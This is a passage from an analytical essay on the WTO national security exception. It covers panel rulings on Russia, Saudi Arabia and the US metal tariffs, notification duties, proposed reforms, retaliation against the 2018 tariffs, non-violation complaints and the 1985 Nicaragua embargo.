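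The marking case had smaller economic stakes. In July 2020 the United States found that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment under certain American laws. From that November, US customs required goods made in Hong Kong to be marked "China". Hong Kong, which is a separate WTO member, complained that its exporters lost the benefit of Hong Kong's reputation. The panel agreed that the rule broke Article IX, which requires equal treatment in origin marking.

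The United States replied that China's actions in Hong Kong threatened its essential security. The panel accepted that the United States and other governments were seriously concerned, but it required something close to a breakdown in relations. The United States still traded and cooperated with Hong Kong and mainland China in many fields, so the defence failed.

Under this standard, a government that expects to defend a security measure might do better before a panel if it escalates the quarrel first. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar, and the panel treated that as evidence of an emergency. The United States had kept most of its ties and changed a label, which weakened its case. No government seems to have escalated a quarrel for this reason.

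### Does the plausibility test prove anything?

Few rulings have depended on the test so far. The Russian and Saudi panels applied it, but the panels in the American cases stopped once they found no emergency. *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, by Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, criticises the panels for examining when a state may act but neglecting how it acts. *Separating the political from the economic* (2021), an article on the Russian case, finds the panel's reasoning on plausibility circular.

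The report gives some support to the charge of circularity. Russia never stated its interests clearly, so the panel inferred them from the emergency, then asked whether the measures had a plausible connection to that same emergency. The transit ban of November 2014 shows how loose the connection could be. Other countries had imposed sanctions on Russia because of the events in Ukraine. Russia responded by banning their food, and the transit ban stopped that food from entering through Belarus. Each step makes sense, but none involves a danger to Russian territory or people that the ban would reduce. The panel also used the sanctions twice, first as evidence of the emergency and then as part of the reason for the measures.

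The United States made a related complaint, calling the report seriously flawed, partly because the panel had in effect assembled a defence that Russia had not made. This is a fair criticism of how the panel handled the evidence, but it is odd given the US view that Russia did not have to make a defence at all.

Saudi Arabia's failure on one of its two measures suggests that the test has some force. Both measures involved the same emergency and the same security interest, so the different results must come from how each measure was connected to that interest. But the failure to prosecute beoutQ was an easy case, because it had no visible relation to terrorism. A government with competent lawyers could probably describe most trade restrictions in a way that passes the test.

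The treaty leaves panels little room to demand proof that a measure works. Article XXI lets a state do what "it considers necessary", so a panel that required such proof would be judging necessity itself. *Separating the political from the economic* similarly argues that the ruling fails economic scrutiny but fits the legal design of the exception.

The complaint that panels neglect "how" rests on economics. Different policies suit a government that wants its mills to produce more steel and one that wants the country to import less. In a simple market that illustrates this, domestic output is half the price producers receive, and purchases are 100 minus half the price buyers pay. At a world price of 60, domestic firms make 30 units and buyers purchase 70, so 40 are imported.

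- A tariff of 10 raises the domestic price to 70. Output rises to 35, purchases fall to 65, and imports fall to 30.
- A subsidy of 10 per unit gives producers the same 70, so output again rises to 35. But buyers still pay 60 and still take 70 units, and imports fall only to 35.

The subsidy achieves an output goal without making steel more expensive for car makers. The tariff is better for reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, because it would take a subsidy of 20 to cut imports to 30. The American administration cared about both in 2018, but its capacity target was about output. For that goal, the tariff it chose was the more wasteful policy, and it also hit allies. The panels never examined this choice because they had already ruled that no emergency existed.

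It is doubtful that panels should rule on whether a state could have chosen a cheaper policy, since the clause leaves the choice of instrument to the state. The economic comparison seems more useful as evidence about good faith. If a cheaper policy would obviously have served the stated purpose, a panel has some reason to doubt that this was the real purpose. But governments also choose wasteful tariffs for honest reasons, for instance because a legislature will not pay for a subsidy.

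### Do the rulings change anything?

In response to the steel reports, the United States said it would not remove the tariffs or let WTO panels decide matters of its essential security. It has so far not complied, as predicted in the 2019 blog post, and because of the appeals it has no formal duty to do so.

The tariffs eased only through negotiation. Before the panels reported, the EU, Japan and Britain had agreed to replace them with quotas, and India settled its complaint in 2023. Affected states had also raised tariffs on American goods without waiting for a ruling.

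The rulings are arguably useful because they constrain other governments more than they constrain the United States. Panels with different members have each rejected the self-judging argument, so a smaller country would be unwise to rely on it. The adopted report in the Russian case also gives later panels a starting point, although it does not bind them. The benefit is modest and depends on governments caring whether they lose. Saudi Arabia presumably cared enough to defend itself in detail, but it appealed when it lost.

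### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

The United States has since made much broader security claims. In March 2025 it restored the 25 per cent steel tariff for countries that had been exempt and raised the aluminium tariff to the same level. In June it doubled both tariffs for most countries. It also used the same 1962 statute to impose tariffs on cars, copper, timber and, from January 2026, some advanced chips.

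The president imposed a second group of tariffs by declaring national emergencies under a 1977 law. He cited fentanyl as grounds for tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, and also migration for Canada and Mexico. For the tariffs on nearly every country announced in April 2025, he cited persistent trade deficits. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs, but the ruling did not affect tariffs under the 1962 statute.

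An emergency under American law is not necessarily an emergency in international relations. Under the panels' reasoning, the claim based on trade deficits would be the easiest to reject, since the Russian panel held that economic differences alone do not qualify and the steel panels required something comparable to war. The fentanyl claim is harder to reject because drug smuggling threatens public order, which the Russian panel counted among essential security interests. The United States would still have to show that its relations with Canada, for example, had reached a crisis of the required gravity, and that a tariff on most Canadian goods was a plausible response to smuggling.

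No panel has yet ruled on these questions. China, Canada and Brazil requested consultations with the United States over tariffs in 2025. Brazil has since requested a panel, and that first request was blocked. In the Russian case, the United States told the panel that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible for review", according to the WTO report. It gave Brazil much the same answer in August 2025.

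## What must an invoking state disclose and discuss?

Article XXI does not require a government to tell its trading partners about its security measures or discuss them, though it could do both while still refusing to let a panel judge them. Governments disagree about how far paragraph (a) allows them to withhold information. In the dispute over the 2018 metal tariffs, the United States argued that a member invoking the exception need not supply any information, while the EU argued that a member that withholds information must at least explain why. Pinchis-Paulsen (2022) notes in *Let's Agree to Disagree* that Russia relied on the same paragraph when it refused to give evidence about its transit restrictions. The panel in that case did not rule on the point.

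The duties that do exist come from a GATT decision of 1982, from other WTO agreements and from routine reporting procedures.

### The Falklands embargo

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. According to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *Argentina Sanctions*, the foreign ministers of the European Economic Community's (EEC) ten members agreed in principle on 10 April to ban Argentine imports. The EEC published its regulation six days later. Canada and Australia imposed their own bans.

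The EEC, Canada and Australia did not notify GATT of their bans on Argentine imports, so Argentina (1982) did so in June, complaining that they had refused to respect their obligations. Its notice set out the terms of each ban. The EEC exempted goods already in transit, goods under existing contracts and goods with import documents that predated the ban. Its ban was due to lapse on 17 May, but the EEC extended it by a week and then indefinitely. Canada and Australia made similar exemptions and set no end date.

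All of this was already public, in official gazettes and a notice to importers, so the three were not hiding anything. They presumably saw notifying GATT as a first step towards having to justify themselves there.

After consultations on a revised draft, the members adopted a decision on 30 November, more than seven months after the EEC's ban began. GATT's *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982) has three points:

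- Subject to paragraph (a), members should receive information "to the fullest extent possible" about trade measures taken under Article XXI.
- All members affected by such a measure "retain their full rights under the General Agreement".
- Members may ask the GATT Council to consider the matter further.

The first point leaves out who must inform the others, when, and in how much detail. A government could send a two-line notice a year late and claim to have complied, or send nothing and cite paragraph (a). The second point preserves affected states' existing rights, such as the right to ask for consultations, but adds no new ones.

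### Does the decision bind?

Pinchis-Paulsen calls the decision non-binding but describes a duty to inform in the same sentence. In *A Proposal for a Committee on National Security at the WTO*, Lester and Manak (2020) treat the decision as imposing a requirement but want a stronger one.

The text partly supports both views. The members used the formal words "decide that", and the version of GATT now in force incorporates earlier decisions of this kind. But they also wrote "should" where a treaty would normally say "shall", and they called the contents "procedural guidelines", to apply until they formally interpreted Article XXI. The decision therefore seems to be part of WTO law but to impose only a weak obligation. A panel assessing a government's good faith might still count its silence against it.

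The GATT parties never adopted a formal interpretation of Article XXI. In 1988, during the negotiations that created the WTO, Nicaragua proposed a review of the article with Argentina's support (SUNS, 1988). Both countries had faced security embargoes that decade. The negotiators left the article unchanged.

### Firmer duties in other agreements

The same negotiators wrote a duty to notify into the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article XIV bis:2 requires members to inform the WTO's services council "to the fullest extent possible" of security measures and "of their termination". The phrase from 1982 thus became binding for services but not for goods. GATS has its own version of paragraph (a), so a government can still withhold details, but it must report that the measure exists.

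The United States used this procedure to report its measures against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. According to Pinchis-Paulsen, a government using the standard form identifies the GATS article concerned, describes the measure and names the agency that enforces it. A year later China noted in the council that the United States had revoked the measures. The two governments could do all this without agreeing on whether the apps were dangerous.

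For goods, GATT Article X requires members to publish their trade rules promptly, so that governments and traders can learn about them. The bans on Argentine goods would have met this requirement. A government could argue that Article XXI overrides Article X, since the exception applies to the whole agreement, but it will rarely need to, because importers must know about a ban to obey it. The publication requirement is less effective against informal pressure, such as a quiet instruction to officials to delay licence applications. Article X also doesn't require a government to give its reasons.

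The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product standards, has the most developed procedure. A member normally notifies a draft standard early enough for others to comment. If an urgent security problem arises, it may skip that step, but it must notify the standard after adopting it and briefly explain the aim and the urgent problem. It must also let other members comment and consider their comments. A panel can check whether the problem was urgent. The agreement also lets members withhold security information, so the procedure depends on their willingness to use it.

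### How often governments cite security

Since 2012 WTO members have had a common procedure for notifying quantitative restrictions, which are bans, quotas and licences on imports or exports. Each member is supposed to send a complete list every two years and give the legal justification for each restriction under WTO rules, as the WTO's *How to notify Quantitative Restrictions (QR)* also describes. In principle the procedure covers export controls.

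The blog post *QRs Notified with a GATT Article XXI Defense* (2015) reproduces early figures from a WTO Secretariat report. By May 2015, members had cited Article XXI(b) in 89 cases and the general exceptions of Article XX in 593. Nine members gave no justification for 53 restrictions. The report's percentages imply a total of about 780, so Article XXI(b) accounted for roughly 11 per cent.

By October 2022, Pinchis-Paulsen had counted 282 restrictions that members justified under Article XXI, about 16 per cent of the 1,762 on record that March. Members justified another 22 by Security Council resolutions. The share may have risen because security restrictions increased, or only because more governments with long lists of controlled goods had started reporting. Only 84 members, about half the membership, sent even one notice between 2012 and 2022.

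Many security notices are also ordinary. Seychelles cited Article XXI for restrictions on fireworks and blasting explosives. In the separate system for product standards, 238 notices had listed national security as a purpose by October 2022. One, from Botswana, covered low-foam laundry detergent. Another, from Switzerland, covered the energy efficiency of fridge-freezers, which the Swiss government linked to the security of the electricity supply. The number of notices is therefore a poor indicator of how many measures are in dispute, since governments seem most willing to report restrictions that nobody would challenge.

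### What talks can achieve when neither side yields

Suppose a country bans port cranes made by a rival because it fears that the maker could switch them off remotely. The rival won't accept that its cranes are dangerous, and the country won't lift the ban. They could still agree on several things:

- **Narrower scope:** the ban covers only cranes with remote-control software.
- **Exemptions:** ports may take delivery of cranes they have already ordered.
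- **An end date:** the ban lapses after two years unless the government renews it.
- **Early warning:** the government gives 60 days' notice before it bans other port equipment.

The embargo on Argentina shows that governments can make such adjustments even during a war. All three bans spared existing contracts, and the EEC's had an end date, though nobody had negotiated these terms with Argentina. The end date did little more than make the EEC decide twice in May whether to continue its ban, and the second time the EEC removed the end date.

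Talks are less useful when a measure is meant to cause economic harm. WTO committees usually look for a less restrictive way to reach the same goal, but Pinchis-Paulsen points out that there may be none for sanctions like those on Russia, where governments want to maximise that harm. The American metal tariffs were easier to adjust, because a quota could let in some European steel while still protecting American mills.

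The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) provides some evidence of how often ordinary trade talks resolve complaints. A trade concern is a complaint that one member raises about another's measure in a WTO body, without starting a legal dispute. Members raised 241 in the Goods Council between 1995 and May 2026. By the end of October 2026, the members that raised them had reported 46 as resolved and 39 as partly resolved, 35 per cent in all. The true figure could be higher, because some members have not reported outcomes. But the concerns cover every kind of trade measure, and security disputes are probably resolved less often than average.

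In 2019, for example, China objected in the market access committee to Australia's exclusion of Chinese equipment from its 5G network. It also accused the United States of abusing the security exception to restrict dealings with Chinese telecommunications companies. China was able to state its case to the whole membership, but the United States declined to comment and no discussion followed.

### A committee on national security

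Lester and Manak want to make that conversation routine. They think a government that cites national security is in effect announcing that it will not comply with an adverse ruling, so litigation cannot settle much. They propose a permanent WTO committee on national security that would meet at least once a year and report directly to the General Council, the body that runs the WTO between ministerial conferences. Members could discuss a measure there even if the government responsible had not formally invoked the exception.

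Each notice would include the text of the measure, the government body responsible for it, the products or services affected and a contact point. The government would also state why it considers the measure necessary and which part of the security exception it relies on. This last requirement may be the most useful, because in the metals cases it would have made the United States choose one of the exception's listed circumstances at the outset.

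A member would submit its concern early enough for the agenda to go out at least ten days before a meeting, which would also give the two governments a chance to talk privately. The government responsible for the measure would have to reply. If the subject were too sensitive to record in minutes, the discussion would move to a closed technical group, ideally with specialist officials from the capitals. Talks on compensation, and possibly retaliation, would follow only if both stages failed to resolve the concern.

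Lester and Manak would like governments to announce restrictions while still debating them at home, which seems unrealistic for many security measures. If a government announces in March that it will ban exports of a sensor in June, the target country will stockpile them before the ban starts. The procedure for urgent product standards is a better model because it lets the government act first and explain afterwards. Pinchis-Paulsen favours similar rules for later disclosure.

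She also suggests that a government could notify other members that it is withholding information. For example, it might report that it has restricted certain exports, will not identify the intelligence behind the decision, and will review the secrecy after a year. Other members would then at least know what information was being withheld and for how long.

Another suggestion is a WTO confidentiality system with a short list of authorised readers, signed non-disclosure declarations and the destruction of documents after a set period. Businesses already trust such arrangements with their data in some trade cases. Security information is harder to share because the affected state is often the adversary. A government might show its file to a friendly delegation, but it would be least willing to show it to the state with the best reason to see it. Inspections of AI chips raise the same difficulty.

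Delay can also hurt the affected state, whose exporters lose sales while the talks continue. Lester and Manak describe the closed group as a buffer that would keep a measure from escalating into a trade conflict, but a government that wanted to keep its restriction could use the group to stall. Their proposal sets a deadline for offering compensation but none for the committee stage before it.

Setting up the committee is also a problem, because WTO members decide by consensus, and Lester and Manak expected the first Trump administration and some other governments to object. They suggested starting with smaller trade agreements, where willing governments could try out the procedure.

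The WTO Secretariat could do some of the monitoring without a committee. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, Director-General Pascal Lamy had his staff report on governments' crisis measures without first asking members, who endorsed the monitoring afterwards. But members later dropped proposals to extend it. In a March 2026 reform paper, the United States objected to Secretariat reports that assess members' policies without their approval. It would probably object to the annual Secretariat report on security measures that Lester and Manak want.

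### Oversight of how governments decide

Heath's *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order* makes a broader argument for procedure. Heath worries more about governments that use the security exception sincerely than about those that abuse it, who are the focus of most of the debate. Governments now treat pandemics, cybercrime and climate change as security threats. These new claims may have no natural end, and a panel will struggle to tell them from pretexts. Political restraint is also weakening, because governments have more reasons to invoke security than they did during the Cold War.

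Heath therefore looks for options between judicial review and politics that would allow some oversight while leaving governments free to redefine what threatens them. One is to rely more on domestic administrative procedure, in which a government investigates a problem, hears from those affected and records its reasons. Another is to make governments bear more of the cost of their security measures without a judge ruling on the measures themselves.

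If a government banned exports of medical masks during a pandemic, a panel following the reasoning in the steel cases would have to ask whether the pandemic had created an emergency in international relations comparable to war. That test is an awkward fit for a ban on mask exports. A procedural reviewer could ask whether the health ministry had estimated how many masks its hospitals needed and considered the countries that depended on its factories, and when it planned to review the ban. A government with a real shortage could answer these questions fairly easily.

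Procedural requirements can expose a weak case without stopping the measure. The investigation that American law required before the metal tariffs revealed the defence secretary's low estimate of military needs, but the president imposed the tariffs anyway. A determined government can also learn to write documents that meet the requirements. Such requirements suit countries with large, open bureaucracies better than those where a few people decide in private.

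### Do governments obey notice duties?

All of these proposals depend on governments sending notices, and many do not send those already required. The US paper of March 2026 takes its main figures from an earlier British one. By the WTO subsidies committee's last meeting of 2025, 113 members, more than two-thirds of the total, had not submitted the subsidy notice due that year. About half had not submitted the notices due in 2021 and 2023. Many of the notices submitted were incomplete or of very poor quality.

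Governments would presumably comply less with a vague duty to report security measures than with the duty to notify subsidies, which is clearly binding and rarely involves military secrets. Some governments may lack the staff to prepare subsidy notices, but the United States believes that others choose not to be transparent. It points out that a member that fails to notify risks little beyond criticism from other members.

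The European Union's *EU Submission on WTO Reform* says that members currently have too little incentive to notify their measures, and that notified measures should be treated better than those members learn about some other way. The United States has endorsed this idea and suggested first giving a member that missed a notice a chance to correct the mistake. If it still failed to notify, members harmed by the measure could protect themselves immediately, in proportion to the harm. They could not, for instance, block all imports of a product just because its maker's government had failed to report a change in regulation.

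So far members have agreed on a much smaller step, an annual report on notifications, which the Goods Council requested from the Secretariat in November 2026. It will cover 92 requirements across 18 WTO bodies and show how many notices arrive and how late they are. The report will make the gaps easier to see, but it carries no penalty.

The US paper does not apply the idea to security. In its section on the security exception, the United States asks members to agree that each government judges its own measures, and does not mention notice or consultation. The two positions are compatible, because a government could remain the sole judge of its security and still face a faster response from affected states if it did not give notice of a restriction. Paragraph (a) would complicate this, since a government could argue that withholding notice is itself a security measure. Members could avoid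 this problem by accepting a very short notice, stating only that a restriction exists, which products it covers and whom to contact.

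## Can harmed states withdraw benefits under existing rules?

A security measure costs trading partners money even when the government gives prompt notice of it. Suppose a country bans imported drones because it fears that their makers could use them to spy, and an exporting country loses $200 million a year in sales. The exporting country would like to take back something of equal value, for instance by raising a tariff it had promised to keep low. Trade lawyers call this rebalancing when it does not depend on a finding that the other side broke the treaty. But if the security exception covers the ban, the importing country has not breached the treaty, and most of the responses that international law allows require a breach.

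### Responses that need a breach

Within the WTO, the usual response is to retaliate after winning a case. If the losing government has not complied within a reasonable period, the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding requires it to negotiate compensation at the winner's request. After 20 days without a deal, the winner may ask permission to suspend concessions, which usually means raising tariffs above the ceilings it had promised. Ukraine could not use this process in 2019 because the panel accepted Russia's security defence.

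General international law also allows countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts, such as refusing to perform a treaty obligation, that an injured state takes to push a wrongdoer back into compliance. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and may target only a state that has committed a wrongful act. A drone ban that the security exception covers is not a wrongful act under the trade treaty.

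Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party to a multilateral treaty suspend the treaty itself, wholly or partly, between itself and another party whose material breach specially affects it. A material breach means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, or repudiating the treaty without a right to do so. A government that relies on one of the treaty's own exceptions, and meets its conditions, does not commit a material breach.

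If the affected state accepts the security defence, it has no breach to respond to. It can argue that the exception does not apply, but Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding bars WTO members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules. The affected state must first win before a panel, and the losing government can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases. The affected state may therefore wait indefinitely for permission to retaliate.

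A harmed state can still apply some pressure lawfully. If it charges less than its tariff ceiling, it may raise the duty to that level, though it must do so for every WTO member. It may also cut aid or break off talks on a new trade deal. If relations have collapsed, it may be able to invoke Article XXI itself, since the panel in the Russian case did not ask who had caused the emergency. Allies would find this harder to justify. Canada, for example, could hardly have claimed that American steel tariffs had created an emergency comparable to war.

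### How rebalancing works for safeguards

The best-developed rules on rebalancing concern the safeguards that Article XIX allows against import surges. In *A Proposal for “Rebalancing” to Deal with “National Security” Trade Restrictions*, Lester and Zhu (2019) trace the idea to American trade agreements of the 1930s and 1940s. Under a 1942 agreement between the United States and Mexico, a government that withdrew a concession to protect an industry had to give notice and consult. If the talks failed, the other government could terminate the agreement, in whole or in part. The GATT negotiators replaced termination with a milder response, the suspension of "substantially equivalent" concessions or obligations.

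The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* now sets out the procedure in Articles 8 and 12:

1. The government proposing a safeguard gives the main exporting states a chance to consult beforehand.
2. It tries to keep the overall balance of concessions where it was. The two sides may agree on compensation, such as a lower tariff on another product.
3. If they have not agreed within 30 days, an affected state may suspend substantially equivalent concessions. It must first give written notice to the Council for Trade in Goods and wait another 30 days.
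4. It must act within 90 days of the safeguard taking effect, and the Council can disapprove of the suspension.

Suppose a steel safeguard takes effect on 1 March, and talks that begin that day fail by 31 March. An exporting country that then gives notice may raise its own tariffs from 30 April, and has until 30 May to do so. The Council is unlikely to block the increase, because it normally decides by consensus and the exporting country has a seat.

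Often, however, the affected state must wait much longer. It may not suspend anything for the first three years of a safeguard that responds to an absolute increase in imports and conforms to the agreement. A safeguard normally lasts no more than four years, so the bar can cover most of that time. The bar does not apply if imports have grown only relative to domestic production. For example, if a country keeps importing 100,000 tonnes of steel a year while its own output falls from 400,000 to 300,000 tonnes, its imports have risen relative to production but not absolutely.

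The agreement gives no formula for deciding what is "substantially equivalent". A government that thinks the response to its safeguard is excessive can ask the WTO's Committee on Safeguards to review that response.

Compensation was common at first and then almost disappeared. Lester and Zhu cite a GATT count of 20 agreements or offers by 1987, of which ten came in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s and two after that. This was partly because tariffs had fallen, so governments had fewer worthwhile reductions to offer.

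### Retaliation against the metal tariffs

Several governments used this procedure against the American tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018. They relied on the same argument as the complainants in the steel cases, that the tariffs were really safeguards. On that theory they could retaliate without winning a case first. Lester and Zhu give totals for four of them:

| Retaliating member | Extra duties | US goods covered |
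|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 to 25 per cent | $12.05 billion |
| Mexico | 7 to 25 per cent | $3.7 billion |
| European Union | 10 to 25 per cent | $2.91 billion |
| China | 15 to 25 per cent | $2.52 billion |

Together these duties covered about $21 billion of American goods, while the metal tariffs covered an estimated $44.9 billion of imports. India, Russia and Turkey retaliated too. Turkey's duties ranged from 4 to 70 per cent on goods including nuts, rice, tobacco, coal and make-up, according to Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkeys Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023).

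China responded within days to the American metal tariffs, which took effect on 23 March 2018. According to the WTO panel report on its response, *China* (2023), it asked for consultations on 26 March, notified its proposed suspension on 29 March and imposed its duties on 2 April. The duties covered 128 product codes, with an extra 25 per cent on eight, including pork, and 15 per cent on the rest, including fruit. On 4 April the United States replied that it saw no basis for consultations because its tariffs were not safeguards.

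Even if the American measures had been safeguards, China would have acted too early, four days after its notice instead of 30. It did take some account of the three-year bar, stating in its notice that it was responding only to the part of the measures that did not result from an absolute increase in imports between 2014 and 2016.

### Why the panels rejected the safeguard theory

The United States brought complaints against the retaliation in July 2018. It won the two that led to panel reports, against China in August 2023 and against Turkey in December 2023. Both panels held that the right to suspend concessions did not apply, so the duties had to comply with the ordinary rules. The WTO's *Turkey* (2023) concludes that Turkey's duties broke the most-favoured-nation rule because they applied only to American goods. China's duties also exceeded its tariff ceilings on all but five of the 128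 product codes.

The Chinese case depended largely on the phrase "pursuant to". The exclusion that the steel panels had applied covers measures that a member takes "pursuant to" other GATT provisions, and China argued that this meant measures consistent with those provisions. On that reading, the steel rulings of December 2022 would have helped China, because the safeguard rules could have covered tariffs that failed under Article XXI.

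The panel decided that "pursuant to" meant only that the government had acted under another provision, lawfully or not. The agreement uses "conforms with" in neighbouring paragraphs when it requires conformity, and the French text has *en vertu de* ("by virtue of"). The negotiators had also removed the words "consistent with" from earlier drafts of the exclusion.

The panel then looked at how the American tariffs worked. They were based on a national-security statute and covered metals that the Commerce Department had linked to defence and critical infrastructure. The president had exempted some countries, citing their security relationships with the United States.

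The panel thus agreed with the steel panels that the safeguard rules did not cover the tariffs. This is a sound reading of the text, but it meant that the affected states could not use the quick response allowed against a safeguard. The slower response to a breach was also unavailable, because the United States had appealed the rulings against it.

China also objected that the 90 days allowed for a response were too short for any state to get a panel to confirm that a measure was a safeguard. The panel replied that states do not always need confirmation, since they may agree on what the measure is. When they disagree, however, the retaliating state has to act first and learn years later whether it was entitled to. *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT*, a legal commentary, describes a natural tension between the right to rebalance and the procedure for settling disputes.

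Lester and Zhu argued in 2019 that the safeguard theory had little legal basis because the United States had not used its safeguards law or notified the tariffs as safeguards. They also worried that governments were answering one violation with another, which would make people question whether the rules had any value.

In the Chinese case, USTR (2023) said that China had retaliated with "sham 'safeguard' tariffs". China's commerce ministry called its duties legitimate and blamed American protectionism, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry studying WTO panel report concerning U.S. Section 232 measures* (2023). China appealed in September, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *China appeals WTO dispute panel report regarding Chinese duties on US products* (2023). This appeal into the void protected China's retaliation, just as a US appeal had protected the original tariffs.

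The retaliation may still have been useful. The United States reached agreements with Canada, Mexico and the EU on the metal tariffs outside the WTO process, as Hrynkiv notes in *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law*. In those negotiations, the three could offer to remove their own duties. But the United States had other reasons to settle, including that it wanted a new trade agreement with Canada and Mexico ratified, so the deals are weak evidence that retaliation worked.

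Governments still use the safeguard theory. In May 2025 India notified the WTO that it proposed suspending concessions over the restored metal tariffs. It estimated that the tariffs affected $7.6 billion of its exports and would cost $1.91 billion in duties, and it proposed to collect the same amount on American goods. After the United States doubled the tariffs, India doubled its figure to $3.82 billion. The United States replied, much as it had to China in 2018, that the tariffs were security measures and India had no basis for suspending concessions. That reply is legally stronger after the 2023 reports than it was in 2018, although neither report is binding. Sending a notice also takes little effort and gives a government something to bargain with before it raises any tariff.

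### Complaints that allege no breach

The United States recommends a different remedy for states harmed by security measures, the non-violation complaint. A state bringing one claims that a measure deprives it of a benefit it was entitled to expect from the treaty, even though the measure breaks no rule. The GATT term for this loss is "nullification or impairment".

In 1947 Chile obtained a promise of duty-free entry to Australia for sodium nitrate, a fertiliser. Australia was then subsidising both sodium nitrate and a competing fertiliser, ammonium sulphate. It later ended the subsidy for sodium nitrate but kept the one for ammonium sulphate. No GATT rule forbade this, but it reduced the value of the tariff promise. In 1950 the GATT members accepted that Chile had reasonably expected equal treatment of the two fertilisers to continue while fertiliser was scarce.

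Non-violation complaints succeeded only a few times before 1995, mostly over subsidies that undercut a tariff promise. None has succeeded at the WTO, according to *Straight to Rebalancing*, a 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The complaining state must identify a government measure and a benefit under the treaty, and show that the measure caused the loss of the benefit. A panel presumes this loss once it has found a breach, but in a non-violation case the complaining state must provide "a detailed justification".

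The leading WTO case is *Japan – Film*. In 1996 the United States complained that Japan's regulation of its film market deprived American companies of the benefit of Japanese tariff cuts on photographic film and paper, but it lost. The panel held that a state's expectation of a benefit is legitimate only if the state could not reasonably have anticipated the disputed measure when it negotiated the concession.

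CSIS considers this test a serious obstacle for security cases. Few people expected the 2018 metal tariffs, but negotiators knew that security restrictions were possible, because the American statute behind them dated from 1962 and Article XXI from 1947. The statute's history can support either side. Lester and Zhu count 24 investigations between 1963 and the conclusion of the WTO agreements in 1994, but several concerned oil, and many found no threat to security.

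The film panel made one part of the test easier for complainants. If a government adopts a measure after the tariff negotiations, the panel presumes that the other side did not anticipate it. The government has to show otherwise, and showing that the measure fits a long-standing general policy is not enough. Steel exporters might therefore have passed this part of the test. Future complaints will be harder, since a government that negotiates a steel concession now can hardly claim that it did not anticipate an American security tariff.

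Another obstacle is that a panel must itself determine that the measure breaks no obligation, a rule the United States contrasts with Article XXI(b). CSIS points out that this determination requires the legal assessment that the United States wants to avoid. On the split reading, the panel would first have to check whether there was an emergency.

Non-violation complaints would have put Norway and Switzerland in an awkward position. In January 2023, after both had won their steel cases, the United States suggested that they could bring such complaints instead. To succeed, they would have had to persuade a panel that the tariffs were lawful, a month after other panels had found them unlawful.

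### What would a winner get?

Even a successful non-violation complaint might not allow retaliation. Under Article 26 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the losing state has no duty to withdraw its measure. The panel recommends a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", which may include compensation. An arbitrator can calculate how much the complaining state has lost and suggest ways to settle, but the suggestions are not binding.

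Nicolas Lamp, a professor of international law at Queen's University in Canada, argues that the complaining state could still suspend concessions if it received no adequate offer. Simon Lester disagrees in *Non-Violation Claims Against National Security Measures*, a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog that sets out both positions.

Lamp relies on Article 22, the provision on retaliation. It applies when a government fails to bring its measure into line "or otherwise comply with the recommendations", and a panel in a non-violation case also makes a recommendation. Under the same article, a complaining state should retaliate first in the sector where a panel found "a violation or other nullification or impairment". The phrase "other nullification or impairment" seems to cover a loss without a breach.

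Lester regards Article 26 as a separate system that replaces retaliation. He also thinks Lamp's reading would give the complaining state too much power. A settlement is "mutually satisfactory" only if both sides accept it, so the complaining state could refuse every offer and then retaliate. Lamp answers that the complaining state would have to stop retaliating once the other side offered compensation equal to the loss.

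The text slightly supports Lamp's reading. Under Article 26, the ordinary procedures apply "subject to" a few changes, one of which sets aside only the first paragraph of Article 22. The drafters would not have needed that change if none of Article 22 applied. But no state has won a non-violation complaint at the WTO, so nobody has tested the point.

Lamp also expects these complaints to be faster and less hostile, because the complaining state does not accuse anyone of breaking the rules. The responding government might then be less inclined to appeal, but it could still block a ruling by appealing into the void.

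CSIS opposes the whole approach, arguing that routine compensation for security measures would create a loophole and encourage governments to act first and settle claims later. It also notes that in 1990 the United States wanted non-violation claims to "remain an exceptional concept". The concern about a loophole is reasonable, but the affected states have so far obtained neither compliance nor compensation through the WTO.

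### When there is no trade left to suspend

Nicaragua sought redress through GATT after the United States imposed a trade embargo on it in May 1985. The United States agreed to a panel only on the condition that the panel not examine the validity of the American use of Article XXI or the motives for it. The panel's October 1986 report therefore made no finding on whether the United States had complied with GATT.

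Only the non-violation claim remained. Nobody doubted that the embargo had damaged Nicaragua's trade. But the remedy available under GATT was to let Nicaragua suspend its own obligations towards the United States, and the embargo already barred trade in both directions. A Nicaraguan tariff on American tractors, for example, would have had no effect because none could be sold there. The panel concluded that permission to retaliate would make no practical difference, and it declined to decide whether action under Article XXI could support a non-violation claim.

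A narrower measure leaves the affected state with more trade it can restrict in response. If a country stops selling one chemical to its neighbour but still sells it cars, the neighbour can put a tariff on the cars. The affected state loses leverage as the invoking state cuts off more trade, so a right to suspend concessions is least useful against the most damaging measures. A small economy also has less leverage over a large one. Even before the embargo, Nicaragua bought too little from the United States for a tariff to put much pressure on Washington.

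Nicaragua had also asked that other GATT members be allowed to give its exports special treatment to make up for the lost American market. This would have helped more than a right to tax American goods, which were no longer arriving, but it depended on the generosity of countries outside the dispute. The members never adopted the panel's report, and the embargo lasted until 1990.

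## Would automatic rebalancing work better?

Since 2018, several lawyers and, for a while, the US government have proposed letting a state harmed by a security measure withdraw equivalent benefits without proving a breach. In exchange, panels would stop judging security claims. A government could still do what it thought its security required, but it could lose trade benefits as a result.

### The proposals so far

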